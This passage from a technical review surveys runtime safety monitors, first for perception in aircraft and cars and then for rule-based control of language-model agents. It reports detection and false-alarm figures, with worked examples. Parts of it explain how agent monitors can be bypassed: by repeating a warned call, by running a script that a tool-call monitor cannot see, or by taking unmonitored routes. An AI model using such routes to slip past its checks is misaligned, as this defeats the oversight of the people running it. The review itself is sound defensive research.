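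Designers can also apply the false-alarm limit to whole runs. If each run lasts an hour and at most 1% of successful runs raise an alarm, 100 hours produce about one false alarm, so nearly half of the alarms would be real if detection stayed at 95%. Detection would probably be lower, because the threshold needed to limit false alarms over a whole hour is higher than the one needed for a single check.

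Torfah and colleagues instead train the monitor to account for persistence. They cut simulated runs into short windows and label each by whether the aircraft breaks its requirement within the next few steps. The number of steps depends on how long the fallback needs to take over safely. A monitor trained on these windows can ignore a small patch of skid marks if the aircraft recovers by itself, and hand over control on a long one. The monitor can use data such as the weather and the time of day instead of the camera images that may be misleading TaxiNet. Its quality depends on how closely the simulated failures resemble real ones.

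## Experiments on monitors for perception and driving

In an experiment, researchers know the correct answer for every image or run, so they can count how many errors a monitor catches and how much good output it rejects.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures for evaluating safety monitors. In their general form, they compare the safety and progress of a whole system with and without its monitor. In the simplest version, each image falls into one of four groups, and each measure is the share of all images in a different one of these groups.

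| | Monitor rejects | Monitor accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrong | safety gain | residual hazard |
| Model right | availability cost | usable output |

Suppose a model is wrong on 20 of 100 images, and the monitor rejects 12 of those 20 and 8 of the other 80. The safety gain is 0.12, the residual hazard 0.08 and the availability cost 0.08. Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the model's error rate, here 0.20. A monitor that rejected 20 images at random would have an expected safety gain of 0.04, so a positive safety gain alone does not show that a monitor can recognise errors.

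### The runway experiment

In April 2026, Dario and colleagues applied these measures to their runway detector, which draws a box around the runway in an image. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. They counted an answer as correct only if the detector drew no extra box and the overlap between its box and the true one was at least 70% of the area the two covered together. By this strict standard, the unmonitored hazard was 0.202, or about one image in five.

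Three monitors worked in series: an operational design domain (ODD) check on the aircraft's position and attitude, an out-of-distribution (OOD) check on the four image properties from Torens and colleagues, and an out-of-model-scope (OMS) check that used boxes around the detector's final-layer values. The last column of the table is calculated from the other figures.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of rejected images with errors |
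|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | – |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% |
| ODD + OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 21% |
| ODD + OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27% |
| OOD + OMS | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 26% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% |

Random rejection would give about 20% in the last column, so only the OMS monitor was clearly better than chance at picking out errors. The ODD and OOD monitors were barely better than chance. They are meant to reject conditions that the detector was not built or trained for, rather than errors, and the detector coped with most of those conditions.

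Together, the three monitors caught 48% of the errors and rejected 39% of the images the detector got right. Among the images they accepted, the error rate was still 18%. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught 41% of the errors.

Availability cost rises with each added monitor because an image gets through only if every monitor accepts it, and each monitor brings false alarms of its own. Some of these false alarms coincide, so the combined availability cost of 0.311 is lower than the sum of the three separate costs, 0.375. Adding the OMS monitor to the other two led to the rejection of 1.6 correct images for each further error caught, compared with 4.7 for adding the OOD monitor. The OOD monitor doesn't use the detector's answer, and the detector is right on four images out of five, so most of the images this monitor rejects are ones the detector got right. Dario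 and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

### Corrupted and real images

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues altered the test images with brightness changes, two kinds of blur, fog and noise, each at three strengths, for a total of 15 corruptions. The aircraft's position and attitude data stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not have detected any difference, and they tested only the other two monitors. The table shows four of the corruptions.

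| Corruption | Hazard without monitor | OOD: safety gain | OOD: availability cost | OMS: safety gain | OMS: availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong noise | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.184 | 0.047 | 0.085 |
| Medium defocus blur | 0.421 | 0.421 | 0.579 | 0.094 | 0.116 |
| Strong fog | 0.293 | 0.281 | 0.666 | 0.080 | 0.090 |
| Medium frosted blur | 0.386 | 0.060 | 0.134 | 0.062 | 0.108 |

The OOD monitor rejected every image under five of the 15 corruptions. Rejecting images is sensible under strong noise, where the detector was usually wrong. In strong fog, however, the detector was right on 71% of images, and the monitor rejected nearly all of those. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such conditions are rare. Fog is also outside the detector's ODD, although the ODD monitor had no weather data to check this.

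Medium frosted blur nearly doubled the hazard, but the OOD monitor rejected about 19% of both the blurred and the unaltered images, apparently because the blur changed the four image properties too little. The OMS monitor did worst under strong noise, where it caught only 0.047 of a hazard of 0.816. A likely reason is that it checks values of the boxes the detector draws, so it has nothing to check when the detector misses the runway and draws no box.

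Monitors did no better on real street photographs. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, trained several monitors to predict from weather, time of day and image quality whether an object detector would miss something. Two of them had safety gains of 0.185 and 0.193, while a monitor that raised alarms at random reached 0.202 at a slightly higher availability cost. Salvi and colleagues' own monitor, which produces readable rules, had an availability cost of only 0.014, but it rejected 3% of images. When they counted only missed cars that could lead to a collision, its safety gain was zero. Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same error rate for every monitor, but the sums range from 0.40 to 0.47, so small differences between the monitors mean little.

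### SelfOracle and its successors

A steering network's error on a single image is hard to define, because nobody knows the one correct steering angle for a new stretch of road and a car can recover from many slightly bad ones. Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, therefore counted only collisions and departures from the road as errors. Their monitor, SelfOracle, receives the camera images of a simulated car whose network learned to steer from a human driver. It scores the images by an autoencoder's reconstruction error and tracks the score over time.

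Stocco and Calzana set the threshold by fitting a gamma distribution to scores from normal driving and choosing a value that scores should exceed only with a small probability, such as 1 in 1,000. Unlike conformal prediction, this method depends on the scores following a gamma distribution, including in the upper tail, where there is little data to check the fit.

They then added darkness, rain and snow in 72 simulations. SelfOracle predicted 77% of the failures, up to 6 seconds ahead, with a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal driving. Six seconds would be ample for automatic braking at city speeds, but that was the longest warning. The 1% also excludes false alarms in bad weather. The test favoured a monitor that looks for unfamiliar images, because Stocco and Calzana chose conditions that were absent from the training data.

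SelfOracle has no information about the network that steers the car, so it can miss a failure when a badly trained network leaves the road on a sunny day and the images look normal. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) tested deliberately damaged networks as well as bad weather in the same simulator. Its monitors measured disagreement, either between separately trained networks or between repeated runs of one network with Monte Carlo dropout.

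On more than 250 failures, these monitors detected 6–15% more than SelfOracle and ThirdEye, which uses maps of the image regions the network attends to. The separately trained networks detected most failures without any false alarms. Grewal and colleagues compared many configurations, so the best one's results probably overstate its performance somewhat.

An image monitor can also miss danger from other road users, since a car about to cross the vehicle's path may look ordinary. Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, forecast collisions from speeds, turning rates and distances in CARLA, a more detailed driving simulator. They used the forecasts to choose moments in safe runs to replay with small changes. This exposed 38% more failures than choosing the moments with SelfOracle. The method selects tests rather than monitoring a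 system at runtime, and it relies on exact positions from the simulator, which a real car would have to estimate.

### Whether a monitor needs the model's internal features

*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, September 2026) tested whether access to a network's internal features improves predictions of failure. It mainly studied VAD, a planner that turns camera images into a path for the next three seconds. In the main test, a plan counted as a failure if it was on average more than 2 m from the human driver's path.

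One monitor read 512 internal values from the planner. Another read only 24 values from outside the planner: the vehicle's state, the driving command (such as "turn left") and the planned path. Both were small networks trained on labelled failures.

Advani and colleagues compared the monitors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two failures have scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and three successes have scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The failure has the higher score in five of the six failure-success pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, which makes monitors easy to compare, but a high AUROC does not guarantee tolerably few false alarms at any particular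 threshold.

| Failure | Internal features | State, command and path | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 2 m from the human's path on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Over 1 m to one side after 3 s | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Heading off by over 10° in the last second | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Less than 1 m from a vehicle or pedestrian | 0.705 | 0.703 | – |
| Contact with the road boundary | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

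Any improvement from adding the internal features was too small to distinguish from chance. The first three rows may favour the outside monitor, because they define failure by the planned path, which that monitor receives. The last two rows depend on road users and map boundaries that are missing from that monitor's 24 values, and the internal features did not clearly help there either. A second model, which draws lane maps, gave a similar result, with an AUROC of 0.780 for internal features, 0.825 for the model's outputs and 0.811 for the two combined.

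When Advani and colleagues also counted collisions as failures, the internal features scored 0.844, higher than state and command (0.753) or path and command (0.815), but lower than state, command and path together (0.900). Anyone comparing the internal features with only the first two combinations would have concluded that internal access was valuable.

In the same test, scores that measured how unusual the camera features were did no better than guessing (0.500). They might still be useful after a large change in conditions, such as snow.

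These results are compatible with those of Grewal and colleagues. SelfOracle used only the input images, while disagreement between networks reflects how they respond to those images. A planned path carries some of the same information. Advani and colleagues tested only two models and fairly simple monitors, so a better method might still extract additional information from the internal features. Engineers who want to use internal features should first check how well the outputs alone perform.

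### How turns can pass for predicted failures

A monitor can get a high AUROC by detecting difficult situations, even if it can't predict which plans in those situations will fail. Heading errors, for example, are common in turns and rare on straight roads. Advani and colleagues found that the driving command alone predicted these errors with an AUROC of 0.795. Among sharply curved paths, where most of the heading errors occurred, every monitor performed close to chance.

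Suppose, for example, that 800 frames come from straight roads and 8 of them are failures, while 200 come from turns and 80 of them are failures. A monitor gives every frame from a turn a score of 1 and every other frame a score of 0. A randomly chosen failure then outranks a randomly chosen success 79% of the time and ties with it another 20% of the time, so the AUROC is about 0.89. Yet the monitor cannot distinguish the 80 failures in turns from the 120 successes. If its scores triggered interventions, the car would get one in every turn or in none. The AUROC calculated on turns alone would reveal the problem, because it would be 0.5.

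### Aircraft centreline tracking

The difficult situations can themselves be a good basis for rules. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) extends the taxiing system described earlier, whose network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line. SYSAI, a statistical program, runs a flight simulator under varying conditions and models the conditions under which the system succeeds. A run takes about three minutes, so SYSAI chooses new runs near the estimated boundaries between success and failure, where they are most informative. R2U2, a runtime monitor, then uses those boundaries in temporal-logic rules while the aircraft taxis.

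The simulations revealed limits that the network's developers could easily have missed. The network had learned only from images taken at 9 a.m. By mid-afternoon, the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway and the system practically stopped working, so He and Schumann wrote a rule that allows operation only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m., although the success rate starts to drop after 2 p.m.

He and colleagues found that dirt on the camera lens was most dangerous near the horizon and near the front wheel. Their monitor locates dark patches in the image, compares them with a map of the risky regions, and checks whether the risk persists. A simpler monitor that reacted to any speck would often take control from a network that was working well. He and Schumann added a second network, which performed worse overall but was less sensitive to dirt. The monitor can switch to this network when dirt appears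 in a risky place, and one of the monitor's 28 rules limits how often it may switch between the two.

He and Schumann give no detection or false-alarm rates for the finished monitor, so the study is better evidence about when the network fails than about how reliably the monitor responds. Some of the rules depend on the network's own estimates. For example, one rule forbids the aircraft to keep pointing right when it is near the right edge, but this rule cannot fire if the network wrongly places the aircraft at the centre.

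### The connected dependability cage

Comparing the outputs of two independent perception models avoids relying on either one alone. Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) did this in *Connected Dependability Cage* with a real Volkswagen ID.3 in a parking lot. One model used a camera and the other used lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. A function monitor compared the objects they detected, but only within a zone around the car that depended on its speed, steering angle and braking distance. Comparing all detected objects would have produced constant alarms because the two sensors cover different areas.

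In the test, a box with a poster of a car stood in the road. The camera model classified the poster as a truck, while the lidar model recognised no vehicle. When the box entered the zone, the monitor detected the disagreement and triggered an emergency stop. With only two models, a disagreement does not show which one is wrong. The full design specifies a majority vote, which needs at least three models.

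A separate anomaly monitor checked whether camera images resembled the training data. It flagged a person lying in the road, and the car stopped and recorded the scene. After Aslam and colleagues retrained the perception model on the recording, the model recognised the person, and the monitor no longer raised an alarm. This does not show that the model would recognise someone else in a different position. Without the alarm, the car's ordinary driving software has to brake for the person by itself.

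Aslam and colleagues give no detection or false-alarm rates for these scenarios, and they tested the two monitors separately. In their design, an anomaly should make the car switch to a simpler perception system that uses fixed geometric rules instead of AI, but they have not yet tested this switch.

### From single frames to accidents

Most of the other results come from simulated or artificially altered scenes. The runway data included real landing footage, but Dario and colleagues left it out because the detector had trained only on synthetic images. Their corruptions changed one thing at a time. Real fog may come with wet runways, dim light and droplets on the lens, and the monitors might do better or worse under that combination. In the planner tests, the car never drove the planned path, so the results do not include corrections the planner might have made a moment later.

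Guerin and colleagues used CARLA to demonstrate a different problem, caused by labeling single frames. In their scenario, a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, and an emergency system should brake when the detector finds someone ahead. The monitor stops the car if the image has too little contrast or if detections change implausibly between frames. They ran the scenario 53 times with faults such as smoke and sun flare, and evaluated the monitor in two ways.

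| What counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on single frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught three quarters of the errors frame by frame with few false alarms, but it prevented only half of the accidents and reduced driving time by 80%. A single false alarm ended the run, so one at frame 20 of 220 removed the remaining 200 frames. The simulation exaggerates this loss, since a real car could start again. It also assumes that the car stops instantly, and the monitor might have prevented fewer accidents with realistic braking.

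False alarms can also make a system less safe, an effect that the single-image measures cannot capture. Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor that double-checks possible emergency landing sites for a drone. If the monitor rejects every site, the drone stops its motors and descends by parachute from wherever it is, which may be above a road. The safety gain was 0.805 and the residual hazard 0.195 when they counted the unsafe sites the monitor rejected, but 0.108 and 0.212 when they compared the sites the drone would finally have chosen.

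## Experiments on rule-based monitors for language-model agents

A language-model agent is in one respect easier to monitor than a car, because it acts mostly through tool calls. These are structured requests with a name and arguments, and software can hold each one until a check is complete. Rules can also refer directly to recipients, files or bookings, whereas a car's monitor first has to recognise things like pedestrians in an image.

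### Between the agent and its tools

An agent works in a loop. The model reads the task and the results so far and proposes a tool call. The surrounding software, called the framework, runs the tool and gives the result back to the model. An enforcing monitor intercepts each proposed call before the framework runs the tool.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) attaches its monitor to the widely used LangChain framework at three points: before a tool runs, after it returns a result, and when the agent declares the task finished. Only the check before a tool runs can stop the call. In AgenticRV, the software behind Ferrando's experiments, a wrapper around each tool holds the request and sends each monitor only the fields it needs. The software translates the monitors' verdicts into a common form, such as permit or reject, and a policy combines them. If the policy blocks the request, the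 wrapper does not call the tool.

### An AgentSpec rule

The trigger of an AgentSpec rule can be a particular tool call, a change in the surroundings or the end of the task. The condition is a list of predicates, which are true-or-false functions usually written in Python, and the rule fires only if all of them are true. There are four kinds of action:

- `stop` ends the task.
- `user_inspection` pauses the agent until a person allows or rejects the step.
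- `invoke_action` carries out a predefined action, such as increasing a car's following distance.
- `llm_self_examine` tells the model which rule it broke and asks for a different step.

Self-examination gives the weakest assurance, because the model that proposed the bad step also chooses its replacement.

The following rule is for a household robot. The exclamation mark means "not".

```
rule @stop_pouring_damage
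trigger pour
check !is_into_wettable_object
enforce stop
end
```

Suppose someone tells the robot to fill a mug with water and pour it onto a laptop.

| Proposed step | Trigger | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find mug | no | – | runs |
| Fill mug with water | no | – | runs |
| Pick up mug | no | – | runs |
| Find laptop | no | – | runs |
| Pour | yes | true, since a laptop is not on the list | task stops |

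The predicate uses a list of objects that may get wet, such as houseplants. If the list omits flowerpots, the rule also stops the robot from watering them, so gaps in the list cause false alarms rather than missed failures.

### AgentSpec's results

Wang and colleagues gave a code-writing agent 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories. The agent refused many of them but tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of these, or 79%. Wang and colleagues report a detection rate of over 90%. The counts give 91% if two categories are excluded because their programs did not contain the fault the instruction asked for. Detection varied by category, and the rules flagged only 3 of 25 programs that might leak information through side channels, such as their running time.

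Wang and colleagues inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run because they judged them harmless. The test contained no ordinary programming tasks, so it gives no false-alarm rate for everyday work.

The household test included safe tasks as well as dangerous ones. Without rules, the simulated robot carried out between 15% and 79% of the dangerous instructions in nine of ten hazard categories, and none in the tenth. With rules, it carried out none of them, while its success on safe tasks fell only from 59% to 54%. Twelve rules covered 250 dangerous cases, and the pouring rule alone stopped 96 of them.

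Wang and colleagues ran the driving experiments on Apollo, a system that combines neural networks with hand-written code and contains no language model. The car obeyed the law in every run of eight scenarios where it had previously committed violations. The rules came from an earlier project on repairing these violations, so the result mainly shows that AgentSpec can express and apply such rules.

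### Rules written by a language model

Wang and colleagues also asked o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, to write the rules. For the code and household agents, they showed it a tenth of the risky cases and tested its rules on the rest.

The rules stopped 87% of the risky code. Many of the misses came from rules that copied the examples too closely. For instance, a rule against deleting important configuration files protected the files named in the examples but not similar ones in the same directory.

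For the household robot, Wang and colleagues report a precision of 96% (the share of alarms that were correct) and a recall of 71% (the share of dangerous tasks the rules caught). Elsewhere they say the rules stopped 96% of dangerous tasks, which contradicts the 71% recall. One rule failed to flag the danger of putting a kettle full of wine on a stove. Another prevented damage from spilled liquids by banning all pouring.

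For driving, o1 wrote rules without being given example cases, and they prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios. One rule applied a bad-weather speed limit only in the fast lane. Another made the car stop suddenly for any obstacle within five metres, whereas the hand-written rule adjusted the car's following distance. A human reviewer could probably have corrected both rules.

### Two monitors on one agent

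Ferrando's October 2026 experiment combined two monitors on an agent that responds to computer incidents. A temporal monitor applied the approval-and-checkpoint rule described earlier and rejected reports that the application had labelled as secret. A report monitor checked the report's destination against an approved list and searched the report's text for a particular string that stood for a secret key. A request went ahead only if both monitors permitted it.

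A script made 34 tool requests, six of them unsafe.

| Unsafe request | Temporal monitor | Report monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Repair without approval | blocks | permits |
| Repair with an expired approval | blocks | permits |
| Report to an unapproved destination | permits | blocks |
| Secret report, correctly labelled (two requests) | blocks | blocks |
| Secret report, wrongly labelled as safe | permits | blocks |

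All six unsafe requests went through with no monitor, two went through with either monitor alone, and none went through with both. No configuration blocked any of the 28 safe requests. The wrongly labelled report shows the benefit of giving monitors different evidence, because a second monitor that relied on the same label would have made the same mistake.

In a separate test with several incidents, the agent made eight report requests, six unsafe and two safe. The complete system handled all eight correctly. When Ferrando removed the incident identifiers, one unsafe report went out because an approval for one incident counted for another. When he kept the identifiers but sent the temporal monitor only events from the external reporting tool, the monitor received no approvals and blocked both safe reports.

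Ferrando also compared the temporal monitor with a separately written evaluator. He used six kinds of event and generated all 1,554 sequences of one to four events. Comparing the verdicts after every event gave

6 × 1 + 36 × 2 + 216 × 3 + 1,296 × 4 = 5,910 comparisons,

with no mismatch. Four events are too few for an approval or a checkpoint to expire under this rule, so he tested 35 further combinations of ages on both sides of the limits. The monitor permitted a repair exactly when both were recent enough. These checks are good evidence that the monitor implements its formula correctly.

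### Deterministic checks and task success

Blocking usually lowers task success somewhat, as it did in the household test. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found in *Reason Less, Verify More* that blocking can also raise it. They tested agents that change bookings under a written policy in simulated airline customer service. The tools accept any well-formed request, even one the policy forbids. If the agent cancels a ticket that the customer is not entitled to cancel, the tool reports success even though the database is now wrong. With gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, 78% of failures were silent errors of this kind.

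Reddy and colleagues added four short checks that compare each proposed change with the database. If a check fails, the tool does not run, and the agent gets the reason and can try something else.

| Model | Runs per condition | Success without checks | Success with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| gpt-4o-mini, repeated | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% |

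The share of tasks that gpt-4o-mini completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. The gain came mostly from tasks in which a check fired, as one would expect if the checks caused it. The evidence is weaker for GPT-5.2, a stronger model, because Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test and the 95% confidence interval for its gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points.

The quality of the checks varied greatly. The cancellation check was right all 161 times it fired, but a baggage check was right only 2 of the 42 times it fired. When Reddy and colleagues removed one check at a time from a larger set of five, task success fell without the cancellation check and rose by 3 to 6 points without any one of the other four. Ray's strict gate, which blocked most calls, lowered task success, so precision seems to matter more than the number of rules.

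In one task, the customer lies to get a refund. The checks handled this correctly because they used the database rather than the customer's claims. In another, the agent kept triggering the same check and never completed the task. In a retail version of the test, where the tools already reject forbidden changes, extra checks did not help. Reddy and colleagues did not test whether stating the same rules more forcefully in the prompt would have worked as well.

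In *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) got a similar improvement on a larger test of 500 real software problems. A language model first lists what the agent should examine before it edits code, such as the functions that call the one it wants to change. Ordinary software then checks the agent's recorded actions and holds an edit until the agent has examined them all. After three holds, the edit goes ahead anyway.

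With one agent framework, the monitor raised GPT-5-mini's success rate from 56.2% to 68.0%, fixing 68 failures and causing 9 new ones, and raised MiniMax-M2.5's from 75.8% to 80.6%. With another framework, the gains were 10.4 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 5.0 for MiniMax-M2.5. These rules concern the quality of the work rather than safety, but the results show that a hold can help even a fairly capable agent.

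### Checking outcomes instead of calls

A permitted call can still have an effect that nobody approved. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that marks an invoice as paid in a database that automatically creates a notification whenever an invoice changes. The agent's command does not mention the notification, so a monitor that reads only the command cannot detect it.

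Zhang and colleagues' system, EffectMatch, requires the application to state the permitted changes in advance. It runs the command in a database transaction that it keeps open so it can still undo everything. It records all changes, including those made by automatic procedures, and makes them permanent only if they match the permitted ones. In the invoice example, it finds two changes where the application permitted one, and undoes both.

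On three database tasks, Zhang and colleagues compared EffectMatch with an AgentSpec rule they wrote to check the visible commands. The AgentSpec rule rejected all nine runs with a visible forbidden change. It accepted all 27 runs in which the command was unchanged but the database added a record, left one out or altered a value. It could not have detected these errors, because the commands were identical to those in the correct runs. EffectMatch rejected all 27, and both systems accepted all the correct runs.

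Outcome checks can also prevent false alarms. Zhang and colleagues repeated a tool call in 36 runs across 12 shopping, customer-support and travel tasks. The repetition did not change the result in 27 runs, and EffectMatch accepted all of these and rejected the other nine. A simpler system that undid a task after any tool error blocked 12 of the 27 harmless runs and accepted all nine harmful ones.

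The main difficulty with EffectMatch is that someone has to specify the exact outcome in advance. For a broader test on 206 tasks, Zhang and colleagues used saved results from earlier correct runs, which would not exist for a new task. EffectMatch also cannot hold back changes in many outside services, so when it finds a wrong result there, it can only stop the steps that depend on that result.

### Predicting an unsafe state

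All these monitors respond to something the agent has proposed or done. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun, 2025) instead estimates how likely a run is to stay safe. It describes each moment of earlier recorded runs by a few true-or-false statements, such as "the stove is on" and "the robot is in the kitchen". Each combination of true and false values is a state. *ProbGuard* uses how often one state follows another to build a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. The monitor intervenes when the estimated probability of staying safe falls below a threshold.

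Suppose a robot in the kitchen with the stove on is equally likely to switch it off, which ends the danger, or to leave the room. If it leaves, it has an 80% chance of returning in time. Let *y* be the probability of staying safe while it is in the kitchen and *x* the probability once it has left. Then

*y* = 0.5 + 0.5*x* and *x* = 0.8*y*,

which gives *y* = 0.83 and *x* = 0.67. With a threshold of 0.7, the monitor intervenes when the robot leaves the kitchen. With a threshold of 0.9, it intervenes as soon as the stove is on, and the robot can hardly cook at all.

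The results for a simulated household robot controlled by gpt-4o-mini follow this pattern.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 41% | 59% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29% | 49% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21% | 41% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5% | 20% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 3% | 10% |
| Warn the model | 0.9 | 14% | 48% |

A warning in the model's prompt preserved far more useful work than stopping, but left more unsafe runs.

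In seven driving scenarios, ProbGuard warned of violations up to 38.7 seconds ahead, but only at a threshold of 0.7, where it also raised alarms in all the safe runs. At a threshold of 0.3 it raised no false alarms, but three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation. That is too late for a car at 10 m/s to stop first if it brakes at 5 m/s², since stopping takes two seconds.

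Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun report that ProbGuard used 12% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) than AgentSpec, but they do not compare how many unsafe runs each prevented. They consider automatic construction of the safety formula an advantage, but an expert still has to define the unsafe states, and the probabilities came from only 30 runs per scenario. For driving, they calculate that estimating the probability to within 0.1 with 95% confidence would take between 185 and 1,016 runs. A hand-written rule can also act early. For example, if the stove may be left unattended for at most ten minutes, the rule could fire after eight.

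An accurate prediction may not help if the intervention disrupts runs that would have succeeded. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) describes question-answering runs in which interventions fixed 7 failing runs but caused 11 otherwise successful runs to fail. In one of them, the agent found the right answer immediately but abandoned it after three warnings. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) therefore recommends judging an alarm by whether the response it triggers fixes the failure, and comparing responses with the same number of attempts.

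### Violations spread over several calls

A common objection to rule-based monitors is that they check one call at a time, while many violations involve several. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, point out that a transfer may be dangerous only because of where the agent found the payee. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, examined 1,361 rules in the instruction files of 64 software projects and found that 16% of the rules, such as "run tests before committing", depend on the order of events or the flow of data. At least one such rule appeared in 81% of the projects.

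The objection applies more to AgentSpec's tested rules than to its language. The language's formal definition gives each predicate the history of the run, so a programmer could write a predicate that checks earlier steps. But the published examples mostly check the current step, and the language has no operators for order or time.

Newer systems do have such operators. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, whose rules can refer to the results of earlier calls. *AgentLTL* (2026) describes a monitor that adds the proposed call to the trace and checks the whole trace against rules on the order and number of calls. Depending on the rule, a violation ends the run, returns an error or gives a warning. After a warning, the monitor lets the call through if the agent immediately repeats it unchanged. This allows deliberate exceptions, but an agent that simply tries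 again also gets past the rule.

If an agent writes a script that commits code and then runs it, a monitor of tool calls may not detect the commit, even if it uses the history of earlier actions. Zheng and colleagues therefore check actions in the operating system, where the commit is visible however the agent starts it. A rule that looks for the usual commit program can still miss a different program that does the same thing. The agent can turn project instructions into precise rules, but it cannot weaken rules loaded before it started. On 361 personal-assistant tasks, the system prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without it.

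Long runs also give a monitor more chances to raise false alarms. In one *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) test, runs averaged about 15 calls, and a single false alarm could flag a compliant run. If a monitor raised false alarms independently on 2% of calls, 26% of 15-call runs would have at least one.

### Running costs

The checks themselves take little time.

| Monitor | Operation | Added time |
|---|---|---|
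| AgentSpec | checking predicates, household robot | 1.1 ms |
| AgentSpec | checking predicates, code agent | 2.8 ms |
| AgenticRV | tool call with one monitor | 0.28 ms |
| AgenticRV | tool call with eight monitors | 0.87 ms |
| EffectMatch | typical business task | 1.1 ms |
| EffectMatch | extra check of database settings | about 15 ms |
| ProbGuard | household decision | 5 to 50 ms |
| ProbGuard | driving decision | about 100 ms |

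The AgenticRV figures exclude the time needed to check a real rule, because Ferrando used monitors that returned an answer immediately. ProbGuard's household figures depend on storing the probabilities in advance. Calculating them for each decision took 430 ms. Zheng and colleagues' operating-system checks slowed agent tasks by 1.9%.

These delays hardly matter for an agent whose task takes 10 or 25 seconds, as in the AgentSpec tests. Waiting for a person to approve a step or asking a model to reconsider can take much longer. Blocking steps can also save work. In Xu and colleagues' test, agents used 1% to 12% fewer tokens with the monitor because they spent less effort on unsuccessful edits.

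### Who wrote the rules and the tests

In most of these experiments, the people who wrote the rules knew what the test would contain. Wang and colleagues based their hand-written code rules on the test's descriptions of the risks, Reddy and colleagues tested their checks on the same 50 airline tasks throughout, and Ferrando wrote both the rules and the requests. Ferrando's test also had only six unsafe requests. Even if these had been a random sample, a monitor that misses 39% of unsafe requests would have a 5% chance of blocking all six.

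Some of the models were weak by current standards. Ferrando ran a small language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, only four times, once per scenario. Stronger models may need the rules less often. In the airline test, a check fired in 83 of 250 runs with gpt-4o-mini and in 43 of 250 with GPT-5.2. Stronger models may also be better at finding a permitted alternative after a block, or an unmonitored route.

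The o1 rules give some idea of how rules perform on cases their author has not encountered. They caught 71% of dangerous household tasks, while the hand-written rules caught all of them, though part of this difference may be due to o1's skill at writing rules. Reddy and colleagues suggest a cleaner test, in which researchers fix the rules before trying them on new tasks. Such a test should also include many harmless tasks to measure false alarms.

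## How monitors are validated

A monitor can miss a failure because its rule is wrong, its code has a bug, or the relevant event never reached it. Engineers can't tell which of these happened from a detection rate, but they can find out by asking six questions, each with its own method.

| Question | Main method |
|---|---|
| Is the specification right? | Review against a list of hazards |
| Does the code compute the specification? | Proof, or comparison with an independent program |
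| Does the monitor receive every relevant action? | Coverage test |
| Does it catch real faults? | Fault injection and generated scenarios |
| Does the response work? | Closed-loop trials |
| Does it keep running, and stay valid after updates? | Heartbeats and revalidation |

A good result on one question is weak evidence about the others, since correct code can implement the wrong specification.

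### A monitor for an evacuation planner

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) applies most of these methods to one monitor. It supervises a simulated language-model agent that plans evacuations for a military medical unit. The agent chooses landing zones, requests clearances and shares casualty records with hospitals. The monitor tries each proposed tool call on a copy of the simulated world and lets the real call run only if the result breaks no rule.

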